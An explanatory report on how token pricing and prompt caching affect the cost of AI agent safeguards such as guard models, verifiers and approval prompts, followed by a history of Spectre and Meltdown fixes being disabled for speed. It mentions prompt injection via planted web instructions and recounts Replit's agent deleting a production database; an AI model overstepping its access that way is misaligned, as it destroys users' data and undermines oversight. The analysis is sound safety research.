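# How the cost of running AI agents affects which safeguards developers ship

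## How an AI agent's work is computed and billed

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, carries out a task by using tools. It opens files, runs commands or searches the web, then uses the result to choose its next action. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot are among the most widely used. Because an agent acts on real systems, it can delete the wrong files, expose a password, or follow instructions that an attacker planted in a web page. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are mechanisms inside or outside the model meant to stop an agent from doing harm. Examples include a second model that reviews each action and a dialog box that asks the user for permission.

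Safeguards take money and time to run, and for agents the amount can depend more on where a safeguard adds text than on how much it adds. An agent re-reads its entire history at every step. Few people could afford this if the model provider repeated the full computation each time, but the provider stores most of the earlier work and charges about a tenth of the normal price, or lately even less, to reuse it. A safeguard that makes the stored work unusable can therefore cost many times what its length suggests.

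### The agent loop

Models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI charges separate rates for input tokens, cached input tokens and output tokens, then adds up the amounts. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models may split the same text into up to 35% more tokens than earlier models, so processing the same document can cost different amounts on two models with the same price per token.

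*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a hierarchy of sessions, requests and steps. A session is one continuous piece of work, in which the agent accumulates context: the conversation, the files it has opened and the output of its tools. Within a session, the user makes requests, such as repairing a failing test. The agent resolves each request in a series of steps, each consisting of one call to the model and any tool calls that result. The surrounding program sends the model the context so far, and the model writes a short instruction, such as a command to run. The program runs the command, appends the result to the context and calls the model again, until the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call.

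In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, a request took 8.8 model calls on average. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, reports 6.6 calls per user message in GitHub Copilot and that the agent, rather than the user, started 87% of all calls.

The model keeps no memory between calls, so each call must include the whole context again, from the standing instructions to the latest command output. Suppose a session starts empty and every step adds *a* tokens. Step *n* then re-reads (*n* − 1)*a* tokens, and over *N* steps the re-reading comes to *aN*(*N* − 1)/2. With *a* = 1,700, close to the average growth per step in TraceLab, and *N* = 100, the agent adds 170,000 tokens of new material and re-reads 8.4 million, about fifty times as much. The re-reading grows with the square of the number of steps, while the new material grows only in proportion to it. Agents limit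 the re-reading by replacing the history with a summary when it nears the model's limit, but fewer than one in ten TraceLab sessions reached that point.

### Prefill, decode and the stored keys and values

A model call has two phases. In prefill the model processes the input, and in decode it writes the output one token at a time. *CacheWise* (Tiwari, Peter and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two phases load the hardware very differently. Prefill can process all the input tokens in parallel, which suits the specialised chips that run these models. Decode must produce tokens in sequence because each one depends on the one before it, so a server keeps its chips busy by writing answers for many customers at once. This difference is the usual explanation for why an output token costs several times as much as an input token.

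What the model produces during prefill is mostly a large table of keys and values. In each layer of the model, every token gets three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process token *i*, the layer compares the query of *i* with the keys of all tokens up to and including *i*, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

output*ᵢ* = Σ *wᵢⱼvⱼ*, summed over *j* ≤ *i*, with *wᵢⱼ* proportional to exp(*qᵢ* · *kⱼ* / √*d*)

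Here *q*, *k* and *v* stand for query, key and value, and *d* is the length of a key. The sum excludes later tokens, so new text does not change the keys and values of earlier tokens, and a server can store them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. The cache speeds up decode within a single call. If the server keeps the cache after the call ends, the next call can also skip most of its prefill.

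The same formula shows why the server can reuse a cache only when the new input begins with exactly the same tokens. After the first layer, the numbers that represent token 50 are already a blend of tokens 1 to 50, and the second layer computes its keys and values from that blend. If someone changes token 3, the keys and values of every later token therefore change from the second layer upwards. The server can reuse the entries for tokens 1 and 2 but must recompute the rest, even if the remaining text is identical. Appending text at the end leaves the existing entries usable. One model can't use another's cache, because the two compute different keys and values from the same words. A change early in the input or a change of model is called a cache break. The affected tokens must go through prefill again, at several times the price of reading them from the cache.

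Developers often break the cache by accident. According to *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026), the common causes are timestamps, session identifiers and user details written into the system prompt, which is the block of standing instructions at the start of the input. The paper recommends that developers who need such details put them at the end of that block, where little comes after them.

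A stored cache occupies memory on the same chips that serve active customers. Tiwari and colleagues note that when memory runs short, the server evicts some stored entries and later has to recompute them or fetch them from slower storage. Zhu and colleagues used their timing data to estimate the trade-off between reusing caches and freeing memory. If a server discards a session's cache after one idle minute, at most 85.4% of input tokens can come from the cache, and idle caches take up 0.74 times as much memory as active ones. If it waits an hour, that maximum rises to 98.6%, but idle caches take up about five times as much memory as active ones. A five-minute limit already allows about 94%, with idle caches taking up roughly 1.9 times as much memory as active ones. This may be why five minutes became a common cache lifetime, though providers do not explain their choice in these terms.

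### Prompt caching as a product

Providers sell this reuse as prompt caching. They keep the KV cache between calls, check whether a new call begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, and bill the matching part at a discount. Lumer and colleagues describe how the offers differed at the start of 2026. OpenAI cached automatically. Anthropic had developers mark the points up to which it should store the input, and has since added an automatic mode. Google offered an automatic version without a guaranteed saving and a manual one with a guaranteed discount. Inputs had to reach a minimum length, typically 1,024 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model, and cached entries expired after five minutes to 24 hours. The minimum has since fallen for at least one model. Claude Opus 5 caches inputs of 512 tokens or more, according to the news article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The minimum hardly matters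 for a coding agent with a context of 100,000 tokens or more, but a small checking model that gets a fresh, short input each time may have too little text to cache.

Providers charge for reading from the cache and often for writing to it. Anthropic's *Pricing* sets the price of a write at 1.25 times the normal input price for text stored for five minutes and twice the input price for text stored for an hour. A read costs 0.1 times the input price on most of its models. Five-minute storage therefore pays off after one read, since the write and read together cost 1.35 times the input price, while processing the text twice without caching costs 2 times. One-hour storage pays off after two reads. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same structure with longer lifetimes, at 1.25 times the input price for thirty minutes and 2.5 times for twelve hours. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying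 AI models in Agent Platform* lists no write surcharge yet for the Gemini 4 models. A write rate of 1.25 times the input price takes effect on 12 January 2027, only for the Neon and Hydrogen models.

The table gives standard prices at the turn of November to December 2026, in US dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Fresh input | Cached read | Cache write | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 (5 min), 16.00 (1 h) | 40.00 |
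| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 5.00 (5 min), 8.00 (1 h) | 20.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.50 (5 min), 4.00 (1 h) | 10.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, up to 100,000 tokens | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.125 (5 min), 0.20 (1 h) | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, longer inputs | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.625 (5 min), 1.00 (1 h) | 2.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 10.00 (30 min), 20.00 (12 h) | 40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.50 (30 min), 5.00 (12 h) | 10.00 |
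| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 1.00 | 12.50 (30 min), 25.00 (12 h) | 50.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon | 4.00 | 0.20 | no surcharge | 20.00 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.00 | 0.15 | no surcharge until 12 January 2027, then 3.75 | 15.00 |

Output costs five times as much as fresh input in every row. Until recently, cached reads usually cost a tenth of the fresh input price, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* still listed that ratio for every GPT-6 model in late September 2026. By late November OpenAI had halved the ratio to 0.05 on its newest models, which is also Google's ratio for Gemini 4 and Anthropic's for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic lowered it to 0.025 on Fable 5.2. The fresh input price fell far less steeply, from $10 per million tokens on Fable 5.1 to $8 on Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Reading tokens from an intact cache is therefore getting cheaper faster than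 reprocessing them after the cache is lost. On Fable 5.2, writing a token into the cache costs fifty times as much as reading it back, compared with 12.5 times at the older ratio of 0.1.

Some models also charge more for long inputs. OpenAI doubles GPT-6 Astra's input and cache prices above 272,000 tokens and multiplies the output price by 1.5, according to its *GPT-6 Astra*. Google charges hourly for cache storage on the older Gemini 3 family, on top of the price of a cached read, and doubles the Pro model's input prices above 200,000 tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much above 100,000 tokens, and Anthropic counts cached tokens towards that limit. A developer might pick a small, cheap model like Haiku to monitor a larger one, but if it has to read the agent's full history, it will often be billed at the higher rate.

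How much a real agent saves through caching depends on how its input is laid out. Lumer and colleagues at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers tested this in a controlled experiment. They had agents on four models (GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answer research questions from a public benchmark by searching the web, with a system prompt of 10,000 tokens. Each model ran 40 sessions under each of four conditions. In the baseline, a random identifier at the start of the input made every call unique, which prevented caching. The other three conditions cached the whole context, only the system prompt, or everything except tool results.

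With the best-performing setting for each model, caching cut the cost by 79.6% on GPT-5.2, 78.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 45.9% on GPT-4o and 41.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The time until the first token of the answer fell by between 6.1% (Gemini) and 30.9% (GPT-4o). The paper's abstract gives the lower end of that range as 13%, which leaves out Gemini. On GPT-4o, caching everything made the first token arrive 8.8% later than with no cache, and Lumer and colleagues suspect the cause was the overhead of storing tool results that no later call would use.

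Those models are now old, and the experiment used a long fixed system prompt. In a coding session, the history soon becomes much longer than the system prompt, so the potential saving is larger. Outsiders can easily measure the speed gain, so a cache shared between customers can leak information.

### Measurements from real coding agents

Benchmarks have agents solve isolated tasks, so researchers need logs of daily work to see what people pay for. Two large sets of these logs appeared in 2026.

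For TraceLab, Zhu and colleagues at the University of Washington and two partner universities collected logs of their own day-to-day use of Claude Code and Codex. The logs cover 43 developers and 4,265 sessions between September 2025 and June 2026, with 357,161 model calls and 432,510 tool calls. At June 2026 list prices, this usage would have cost about $40,400. The cache supplied 95.7% of input tokens, and these cached reads made up 59.5% of the cost even at a tenth of the normal rate. Tokens new to the cache accounted for 29.2%, and output, the part users see, for 11.2%.

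Only 19% of the "new" tokens were text that the model had never processed in that session. The rest was old context that had to go through prefill again, mainly because its cache had expired. Caches began to expire when a session had been idle for more than five minutes, and after an hour almost nothing was still cached. Such gaps arise when the agent waits for a person. The cache supplied 97.5% of the input on steps that followed a tool result, against 84.4% on steps that followed a user's message. The live version of the data set, SyFI TraceLab, has since grown to 665,453 steps and gives similar figures: 97.8% after a tool result, 83.2% after a user's message, and 95.6% overall. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the total bill would have been up to 12.8% lower if caches had lasted through every human pause. A safeguard that stops the agent until somebody clicks "allow" creates such pauses.

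On Claude models and GPT-5.5, the server seems to discard the keys and values it computed while writing an answer, so the next step sends that answer back as fresh input. Each output token is therefore billed once as output and again as uncached input before it gets the cheaper cached rate. With GPT-5.4, the server mostly kept the output in its cache. Zhu and colleagues inferred this from token counts because they couldn't see the providers' servers.

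TraceLab's weakness is its population. These are computer scientists who build systems for a living, and their sessions may well be longer than other people's. The Copilot study makes up for that with scale. Liu and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, analysed a sample of GitHub Copilot's telemetry from the first week of June 2026: 3.2 million users, 13.5 million sessions and about 760 million model calls, all from regions in the United States. They had token counts, timings and model names but no text. (The paper gives two token totals that are hard to square, 95 trillion in the abstract and 44.9 trillion prompt tokens in the description of the data. The hit rates are ratios, so the discrepancy need not affect them.)

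The cache supplied an average of 90% of input tokens within a turn, which is one user message and everything the agent does in response. The share fell to 55% on the first call after a new user message, even when the user stayed with the same model. The time the user took to reply explains most of the drop. The median hit rate was 95% or more when the user replied within two minutes, around 70%, with a wide spread, after two to ten minutes, and close to zero after more than ten.

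The 55% can't be compared directly with TraceLab's 84.4% after a user message because the two are different kinds of average. Zhu and colleagues weight each step by its tokens, so long contexts count for more, while Liu and colleagues appear to average over calls. The Copilot totals per turn allow a fairer comparison. The average turn used 582,500 prompt tokens, of which 545,300 (94%) came from the cache, close to TraceLab's 95.7%. The two data sets differ about 75,000-fold in the number of users, but both show that coding agents get most of their prompt tokens from the cache. Neither covers agents that browse the web or operate a desktop.

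### What a typical step costs

To compare safeguards it helps to have one concrete model call to add them to. TraceLab supplies the ingredients. The median step read 119,000 tokens from the cache, took in 875 new ones and wrote 214. A call with these numbers is the typical step. Its cost is easiest to state in cost units, where one unit is the price of one fresh input token on the agent's own model, so that the sum survives the next price cut. With a cached read at 0.1, a cache write at 1.25 and output at 5:

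- cached reads: 119,000 × 0.1 = 11,900
- new tokens, written to the cache: 875 × 1.25 = 1,094
- output: 214 × 5 = 1,070
- total: 14,064 units

Without any cache the same step would cost 120,945 units, more than eight times as much.

The typical step combines three separate medians and is not one observed call, and a step with a median history may not have a median output. In June 2026, input tokens cost $5 per million for the Claude Opus models and GPT-5.5, which together handled most of the traffic. At that price, 14,064 units cost 7.0 cents, which matches the median step cost of 7 cents that Zhu and colleagues computed directly for TraceLab. GPT-5.5 had slightly different ratios at the time, with no write surcharge and output at six times the input price, but its total is almost the same, at 14,059 units.

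The average step costs much more than the typical one. Dividing TraceLab's token totals by its number of steps gives about 147,000 cached tokens, 6,600 new tokens and 520 output tokens per step, or roughly 25,500 units. The gap comes mainly from rare steps on which the cache had expired and the agent had to send its whole history as new tokens. Steps that added 10,000 or more new tokens accounted for more than 70% of all new tokens. This is also why cached reads make up 85% of the typical step's cost but only 59.5% of the overall bill. The typical step reflects a session that is going smoothly, so the average is a better basis for a monthly budget.

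The ratio of 0.1 for cached reads needs the most care because it no longer holds for the newest models. The next table shows what the typical step costs at current list prices.

| Model | Cached read | New token | Typical step, units | Share of cached reads | Typical step, dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.1 | 1.25 | 14,064 | 85% | 0.141 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 14,064 | 85% | 0.007 |
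| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.05 | 1.25 | 8,114 | 73% | 0.065 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05 | 1.25 | 8,114 | 73% | 0.032 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.05 | 1 | 7,895 | 75% | 0.032 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.025 | 1.25 | 5,139 | 58% | 0.041 |

A model's headline price is a poor guide to what an agent costs to run. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 per million fresh input tokens, but a typical step costs over a third less on Fable. Fable's input price is twice that of Opus 5.5, but a typical step costs only about a quarter more.

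Cheaper reads also change which tokens account for most of the bill. If TraceLab's traffic were billed at a read ratio of 0.05 and nothing else changed, cached reads would fall from 59.5% of the cost to about 42%, about the same share as new tokens. At 0.025, cached reads would make up about 27% and new tokens more than half. A safeguard that adds a fixed number of new tokens to every step therefore raises the bill by a larger percentage on the newest models than on last summer's. Writing 200 extra tokens to the cache costs 250 units on any of the Claude or GPT models in the table. That is 1.8% of the cost of a step at the old ratio and 4.9% on Fable 5.2, not counting the small charge for re-reading those tokens on every later step.

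All of these are list prices. Many people use coding agents through a flat subscription and are not billed per token, and the dollar figures in TraceLab are equivalents that Zhu and colleagues calculated, not sums that anyone paid. A company that runs agents on its own models pays for chips, memory and electricity, and the discount for cached reads probably reflects those costs only loosely. A developer who buys model calls from someone else pays the list price, minus any negotiated discount.

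## The safety tax and the argument that cost decides what ships

AI researchers call the extra cost of making a system safe a safety tax or an alignment tax, though the idea is older than the name. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, argued in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017) that a careful project to build very advanced AI would take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever is less, than one that cut every corner. His list of likely causes included two safeguards that coding agents now use in some form: a separate AI that inspects the first one, and human approval of major actions, which limits the speed of everything else.

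Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, popularised the name in a talk in August 2019 and credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* quotes him describing the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The EA Forum's *alignment tax* summarises two responses that Christiano distinguished. Society can find ways to pay the tax, by persuading individual developers to accept it or by helping them coordinate. Or researchers can reduce it, by advancing the kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. For agents, a law that required every developer to review risky actions would be a way to pay the tax, while a detector that did the same job for a tenth of the price would reduce it.

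Researchers first measured the safety tax as lost performance. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave Anthropic's early models a 4,600-word prompt made up of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. With the prompt, the small models did worse on two programming tests, while the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did better. Models of all sizes did slightly worse on Lambada, a language test. The paper reports these results under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", so even this early use of the term allowed for a negative tax, meaning a gain in performance.

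They also pointed out that such a prompt takes up room in the context and wastes computation on every call. At roughly 6,100 tokens, it would add 44% to the cost of the typical step if the server processed it in full each time, or about 4% if the server read it from the cache at a tenth of the price. They therefore trained the model to behave as if it had already read the prompt. This replaced the cost on every call with a one-off cost, although human raters slightly preferred the model that still had the prompt.

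### Four costs under one name

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which Jan Leike wrote while working on alignment at OpenAI, splits the tax into lost performance, development effort and delay before release. This division suits a company deciding how to train a model. For an agent already in use, a more useful division is running cost, delay, lost capability and false alarms.

A safeguard's running cost comes from the computation it uses. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that handle airline bookings and shop orders. One version called its tools directly. The other versions planned each action and had a verifier approve it first, which took 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Part of the increase comes from the planning, so checking alone would use fewer tokens. The comparison also counts tokens rather than money, and cached tokens are cheap.

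Delay is the time a safeguard adds. The guard model in *StepGuard* (2026) took 0.6 seconds per check and made 4.22 checks per task, which came to 2.53 seconds, or 7% of the total task time. The delay depends heavily on how the check is designed. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compared guards for agents that do physical tasks in a simulator. Fixed rules took almost no time, a single call to a small trained model took less than a second per episode, and a guard that reasoned about every low-level action took 22.8 seconds.

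Safety training can make a model less capable. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful questions. With examples that refused at once, the share of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. Examples that reasoned at length before refusing lowered accuracy by only 7 points but left harmful answers at 30.8%. On another model, the same longer examples lowered the score on one benchmark by 8 points and did not reduce harmful answers at all. These were small research models trained with a simple recipe, so the results are weak evidence of how much capability a large developer would lose. Researchers have since tried to shrink the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning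 Models* (2026), for instance, describes a method that freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning.

*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) formally defines this kind of tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if performance doesn't drop. The definition is clear, but it leaves out the other three kinds of tax and doesn't measure gains.

False alarms are harmless actions that a safeguard blocks or delays. The user loses work or has to step in, even though the model could have done the task. False alarms accumulate quickly in agents. If a check wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *N* steps is 1 − (1 − *f*)*ᴺ*. If *f* is 1%, the chance is 9% over nine steps, about the length of an average request in TraceLab, and 63% over a hundred.

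Some of these costs arise once and others at every step. Huang and colleagues' safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips. Leike guessed that all the work on InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, and noted that most such work costs about the same for a model ten times larger. A cost per step grows with use. If each of the 760 million calls in the week of GitHub Copilot data had cost as much as the typical step, a safeguard that added 1% would have cost about $530,000 a week, and a one-off expense of $1 million would have been cheaper within two weeks.

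Lost capability belongs on both sides of this division, since the training happens once but the weaker model answers every call. Leike proposed measuring the loss as the extra computation needed to restore the original performance. If the aligned model must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. Leike's essay gives a tax of 40% for a second example, in which the model writes four answers on a tenth of all tasks. Calculated the same way as the first example, it should be 30%, because only three of the four answers are extra.

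### Two hard cases

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. It adds no tokens and hardly any delay, so it looks free. But somebody has to maintain it, and it may block a website that the agent needs for a legitimate task, which is in effect a false alarm. Neglecting a sandbox can also lead to damage. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, attribute the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to live systems during development work. A definition of the safety tax therefore has to include staff time and lost usefulness. However, the upkeep of a sandbox grows with the number of projects and tools, and hardly at all with the number of steps an agent takes.

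A check that slows every step but replaces human approvals is harder to classify as a tax or a saving. StepGuard's 0.6 seconds per check would add about five seconds to an average TraceLab request. That is a tax compared with an agent that has no safeguards, but probably a saving compared with one that stops to ask for approval. If one approval prompt goes unanswered until the cache expires, rebuilding the cache costs an extra 136,850 units, nearly as much as ten typical steps. So a figure for the safety tax means little unless the reader knows what the developer would have shipped instead.

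### The argument and its weak points

The claim that cost decides which safeguards reach users rests on a chain of reasoning:

1. Agents multiply any cost per step.
2. Developers compete on price and speed.
3. The harm that a safeguard prevents often falls on others, or nobody sees it.
4. Developers therefore drop costly safeguards, weaken them or make them optional, even when they work.

When a safeguard runs at every step, its cost in dollars grows with the number of steps an agent takes, but the percentage it adds stays the same. A check that adds 5% to the cost of each step adds 5% to the cost of the whole request, however many steps it takes. False alarms and delays that users have to sit through also increase with the number of steps, and this matters more than the added cost.

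Even a multiplied running cost may be small compared with the value of the work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed practitioners about 86 deployed systems. Interviewed teams called running costs negligible next to the wages of the doctors or senior engineers whose time the agents save. In the survey, 66% of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond. This is good evidence that many buyers would accept a slower and more expensive agent, but it dates from 2025, and 68% of the systems ran for at most ten steps before a human stepped in. Runs that short barely test the premise that cost decides what ships. Cost did matter to at least one team with high volume, which trained an open model on its own chips because a commercial one would have been too expensive. The premise would gain support if developers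 of agents that run for hours were the first to cut back their checks, but it would be much weaker if those developers' customers never noticed the expense.

**Developers compete on price and speed.** Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for models sold through a programming interface, because customers can easily switch suppliers. The example in his essay is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, whose cautious restrictions blocked some legitimate uses. Its rivals Midjourney and Stable Diffusion launched with fewer restrictions and spread more widely. Leike concedes that the products also differed in other ways, so the case is weak evidence. Recent cuts in the price of cached tokens are better evidence that price matters to these companies.

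But buyers also pay for reliability, so developers can sell a safeguard that lets an agent work unattended for longer. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 38% of practitioners ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority. Some safeguards improve performance. The guard in *ToolSafe* (2026) tells the agent why an action looks unsafe, and agents with this feedback completed more of their legitimate tasks in fewer steps, while their input grew by well under a factor of two. The paper attributes this gain to the guard keeping agents from wasting steps on instructions planted by attackers. If so, a session that nobody attacks would use the extra tokens without the gain. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes another method, Agent-C, which raised usefulness by replacing a forbidden action with a permitted one. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024)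 argues more broadly that a significant tax looks increasingly unlikely.

How customers respond to prices could settle much of this. It would support the premise if they left over a small surcharge for stronger checks, and count against it if they paid extra for them.

**The harm often falls on others or goes unforeseen.** A developer who bears a tenth of the expected harm has reason to spend only a tenth as much on preventing it. Even a developer who bears all of it may not foresee it clearly. *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* observes that before an accident, the accident is less vivid than the danger that a faster rival gets there first or the chance that the precautions turn out to be unnecessary. Pan and colleagues found that teams put quality and correctness ahead of security, although 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data.

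But 52% of those agents served the organisation's own employees, so the organisation that chose the safeguards would bear much of the damage. The developer can also suffer through lost reputation or legal liability. Replit's customer lost the database, but the incident is still associated with Replit. If the premise is right, developers will protect the user's own files better than they protect strangers. If they strengthen their defaults soon after public accidents or new liability rules, the harm does reach them, though with a delay.

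Many safeguards do not work well enough to ship even if they were free, so the argument that developers drop effective safeguards because of cost does not apply to them. Sah and colleagues' verifiers intervened against rule-breaking actions in up to 94% of episodes, but in most settings the agents finished fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule, because they rarely found a permitted way to continue after a block. The models were small, with 9 and 20 billion parameters, and a stronger agent might recover more often. Fast checks can also be unreliable. The guard in *DreamGuard* (2026) needs only 25 milliseconds per call, so developers would have little reason to reject it for delay, but its safety rate in live runs was 73%.

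Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products in April 2026. Fifteen asked users to approve actions, the safeguard that burdens users most, and none used a model to check whether an action matched the user's intent, which requires no effort from users. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers chose human involvement because it is more reliable. The findings also fit the cost explanation, because an approval prompt costs the developer almost nothing in computing, while an intent check usually needs another model call. The survey relied on public documentation, and some developers now replace some of their approval prompts with reviewer models.

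A gap between what people recommend and what they use doesn't show that cost drove the choice either. The security staff interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) advised organisations to host models on their own machines to prevent data leaks, yet they relied on commercial cloud models themselves. Cost could explain that, but so could convenience or the quality of the models.

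A change in cost alone can show whether cost or accuracy keeps developers from adopting a check. If the check becomes much cheaper but no more accurate, and developers then adopt it, cost was the obstacle, whereas accuracy was the obstacle if they wait until it makes fewer mistakes. The most direct support for the argument would be a protection that everyone agrees is effective but that people switch off once they see how much it slows them down.

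## The precedent of Spectre and Meltdown: protections switched off for speed

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two groups of processor flaws that let one program read another's data on most modern computers. The fixes slowed some programs badly and others not at all. Over the next seven years, users, the developers of Linux and the company behind Ubuntu each switched off some of the fixes to regain speed.

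### How processors leaked data through timing

A processor that carried out every instruction in order would often sit idle, waiting for data from memory. To avoid this, when the next step depends on a value that hasn't arrived yet, a modern processor predicts the outcome from earlier runs and continues along the predicted path. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but any data it fetched on the wrong path stays in its cache, a small, fast store of recently used memory. Cached data arrives sooner, so an attacker can work out what the cache contains by timing how long data takes to arrive. Shared language-model caches can leak in a similar way.

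Spectre V1, one of the first transient execution attacks, requires the target to contain code that checks whether an index lies within an array before reading that entry (Behrens, 2022, *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*).

1. The attacker calls this code many times with valid indexes, so the processor comes to predict that the check will pass.
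2. The attacker pushes the array's length out of the cache, which makes the next check slow, and supplies an index far beyond the end of the array.
3. While the check is pending, the processor reads whatever lies at that address, perhaps part of a password, and uses the value to pick which entry of a second array to fetch.
4. The check fails and the processor discards the results, but the fetched entry stays in the cache.
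5. The attacker times how long each entry takes to read. The fast one reveals the secret value.

Meltdown was easier to exploit than Spectre. The kernel, the core of an operating system, can access every program's data. To save time, operating systems kept the kernel's memory in each program's page tables, which translate the program's addresses into physical memory, and relied on the processor to block access. Intel's chips, and some from IBM and ARM, blocked access only after reading the memory, which left a trace of the data in the cache.

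Kernel page-table isolation stops Meltdown by taking the kernel's memory out of the tables that are active while a program runs. The processor must then switch tables whenever the program makes a system call (a request to the kernel, such as to read a file) and switch back when the kernel has finished. The Register's *Meltdown, Spectre bug patch slowdown gets real* explains that each switch also flushes the address translations the processor had stored, so it has to look them up again. Intel chips with the PCID feature can keep some of these translations.

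Retpolines protect against Spectre V2, in which an attacker manipulates the processor's predictions about where a program will jump next. A retpoline is a sequence of instructions that halts speculation, and compilers use it to replace each vulnerable jump. Microcode updates, which change the processor's built-in control code, added other protections, such as an instruction that clears the jump predictor when the processor switches programs.

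### What the fixes cost

In January 2018, The Register collected the first figures from companies and users who had compared their machines before and after the update. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, measured performance losses of 1% to 20%. Users of a storage system for large computing clusters reported losses of 10% to 45% on some programs that read and write a lot of data. Epic Games blamed login problems on patched cloud servers. Most desktop users would notice nothing, and Google and Intel had both stressed that the effect would be small for typical users.

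Behrens later ran a controlled comparison on eight processors, five from Intel and three from AMD, released between 2014 and 2021. Behrens started each machine with Linux's default protections, then disabled them one after another to measure how much each had slowed it. Results often varied between runs by as much as the effects being measured, so Behrens repeated each test until the average was precise enough.

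| Workload | Security boundary it crosses | Slowdown from all default protections |
|---|---|---|
| LEBench, a set of operating-system tasks | program to kernel, millions of times a second | over 30% on older Intel chips, under 3% on the latest |
| Octane 2, JavaScript in Firefox | one website's scripts to another's | 15–25% on old and new chips |
| LEBench inside a virtual machine | virtual machine to host, rarely | within ±3%, hard to tell from noise |
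| File operations on an emulated disk | virtual machine to host, tens of thousands of times a second | median under 2% |
| Three compute-heavy programs | hardly any | usually within ±0.5%, never above 2% |

Most of the fixes add work each time the processor crosses a security boundary, which explains much of the spread in slowdowns. If a fix adds *c* seconds per crossing and a program makes *n* crossings per second of work, each second of work takes *n* × *c* seconds longer. If *c* were 100 nanoseconds, for example, a program making a million crossings per second would take 10% longer, and one making 30,000 would take 0.3% longer.

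The formula leaves out the time a program spends after the crossing refilling the caches that the fix emptied. Robert O'Callahan, who develops the debugging tool rr, ran into this on an older Intel laptop. According to TechRadar, the protections made one job with many system calls take 1.6 times as long, and even the program's own code, which ran outside the kernel, slowed to half speed. O'Callahan suspected that the emptied caches were the cause and rewrote the program to make fewer system calls.

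The tenfold fall in overhead on LEBench came mostly from newer chips that no longer needed the slow fixes. The fixes that chips still needed had not become much faster. JavaScript stayed slow because even the newest processors were still open to the attacks that matter to browsers. The fix for a flaw named LazyFP sped some programs up. Operating systems used to delay saving certain registers until another program needed them, and the fix made them save the registers at every switch between programs, which was quicker on modern chips.

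### Switching protections off

Linux has a start-up option, "mitigations=off", that disables all the protections the kernel can control. Larabel (2021) reports in *Is It Worthwhile Running Intel Alder Lake With mitigations=off?* that some owners of Intel processors from 2018 and earlier used it to regain speed. O'Callahan advised that people can safely do this if they trust all the code on the machine, but should not if they use a web browser. A reader of the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog described following much the same rule, leaving protections on for the laptop used for browsing and turning them off on the offline machines that run models. The reader reported gains of up to 30%. These accounts don't show how common the practice is.

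The option can't recover all the lost speed, because software makers build some protections into a program when they compile it. A programmer replying to intelfx's *What about non-reclaimable performance losses?* (2025) reported that retpolines, one of these protections, slowed the programming system Gforth by a factor of 2 to 9.5. Gforth is an extreme case because it makes unusually many of the jumps that retpolines replace.

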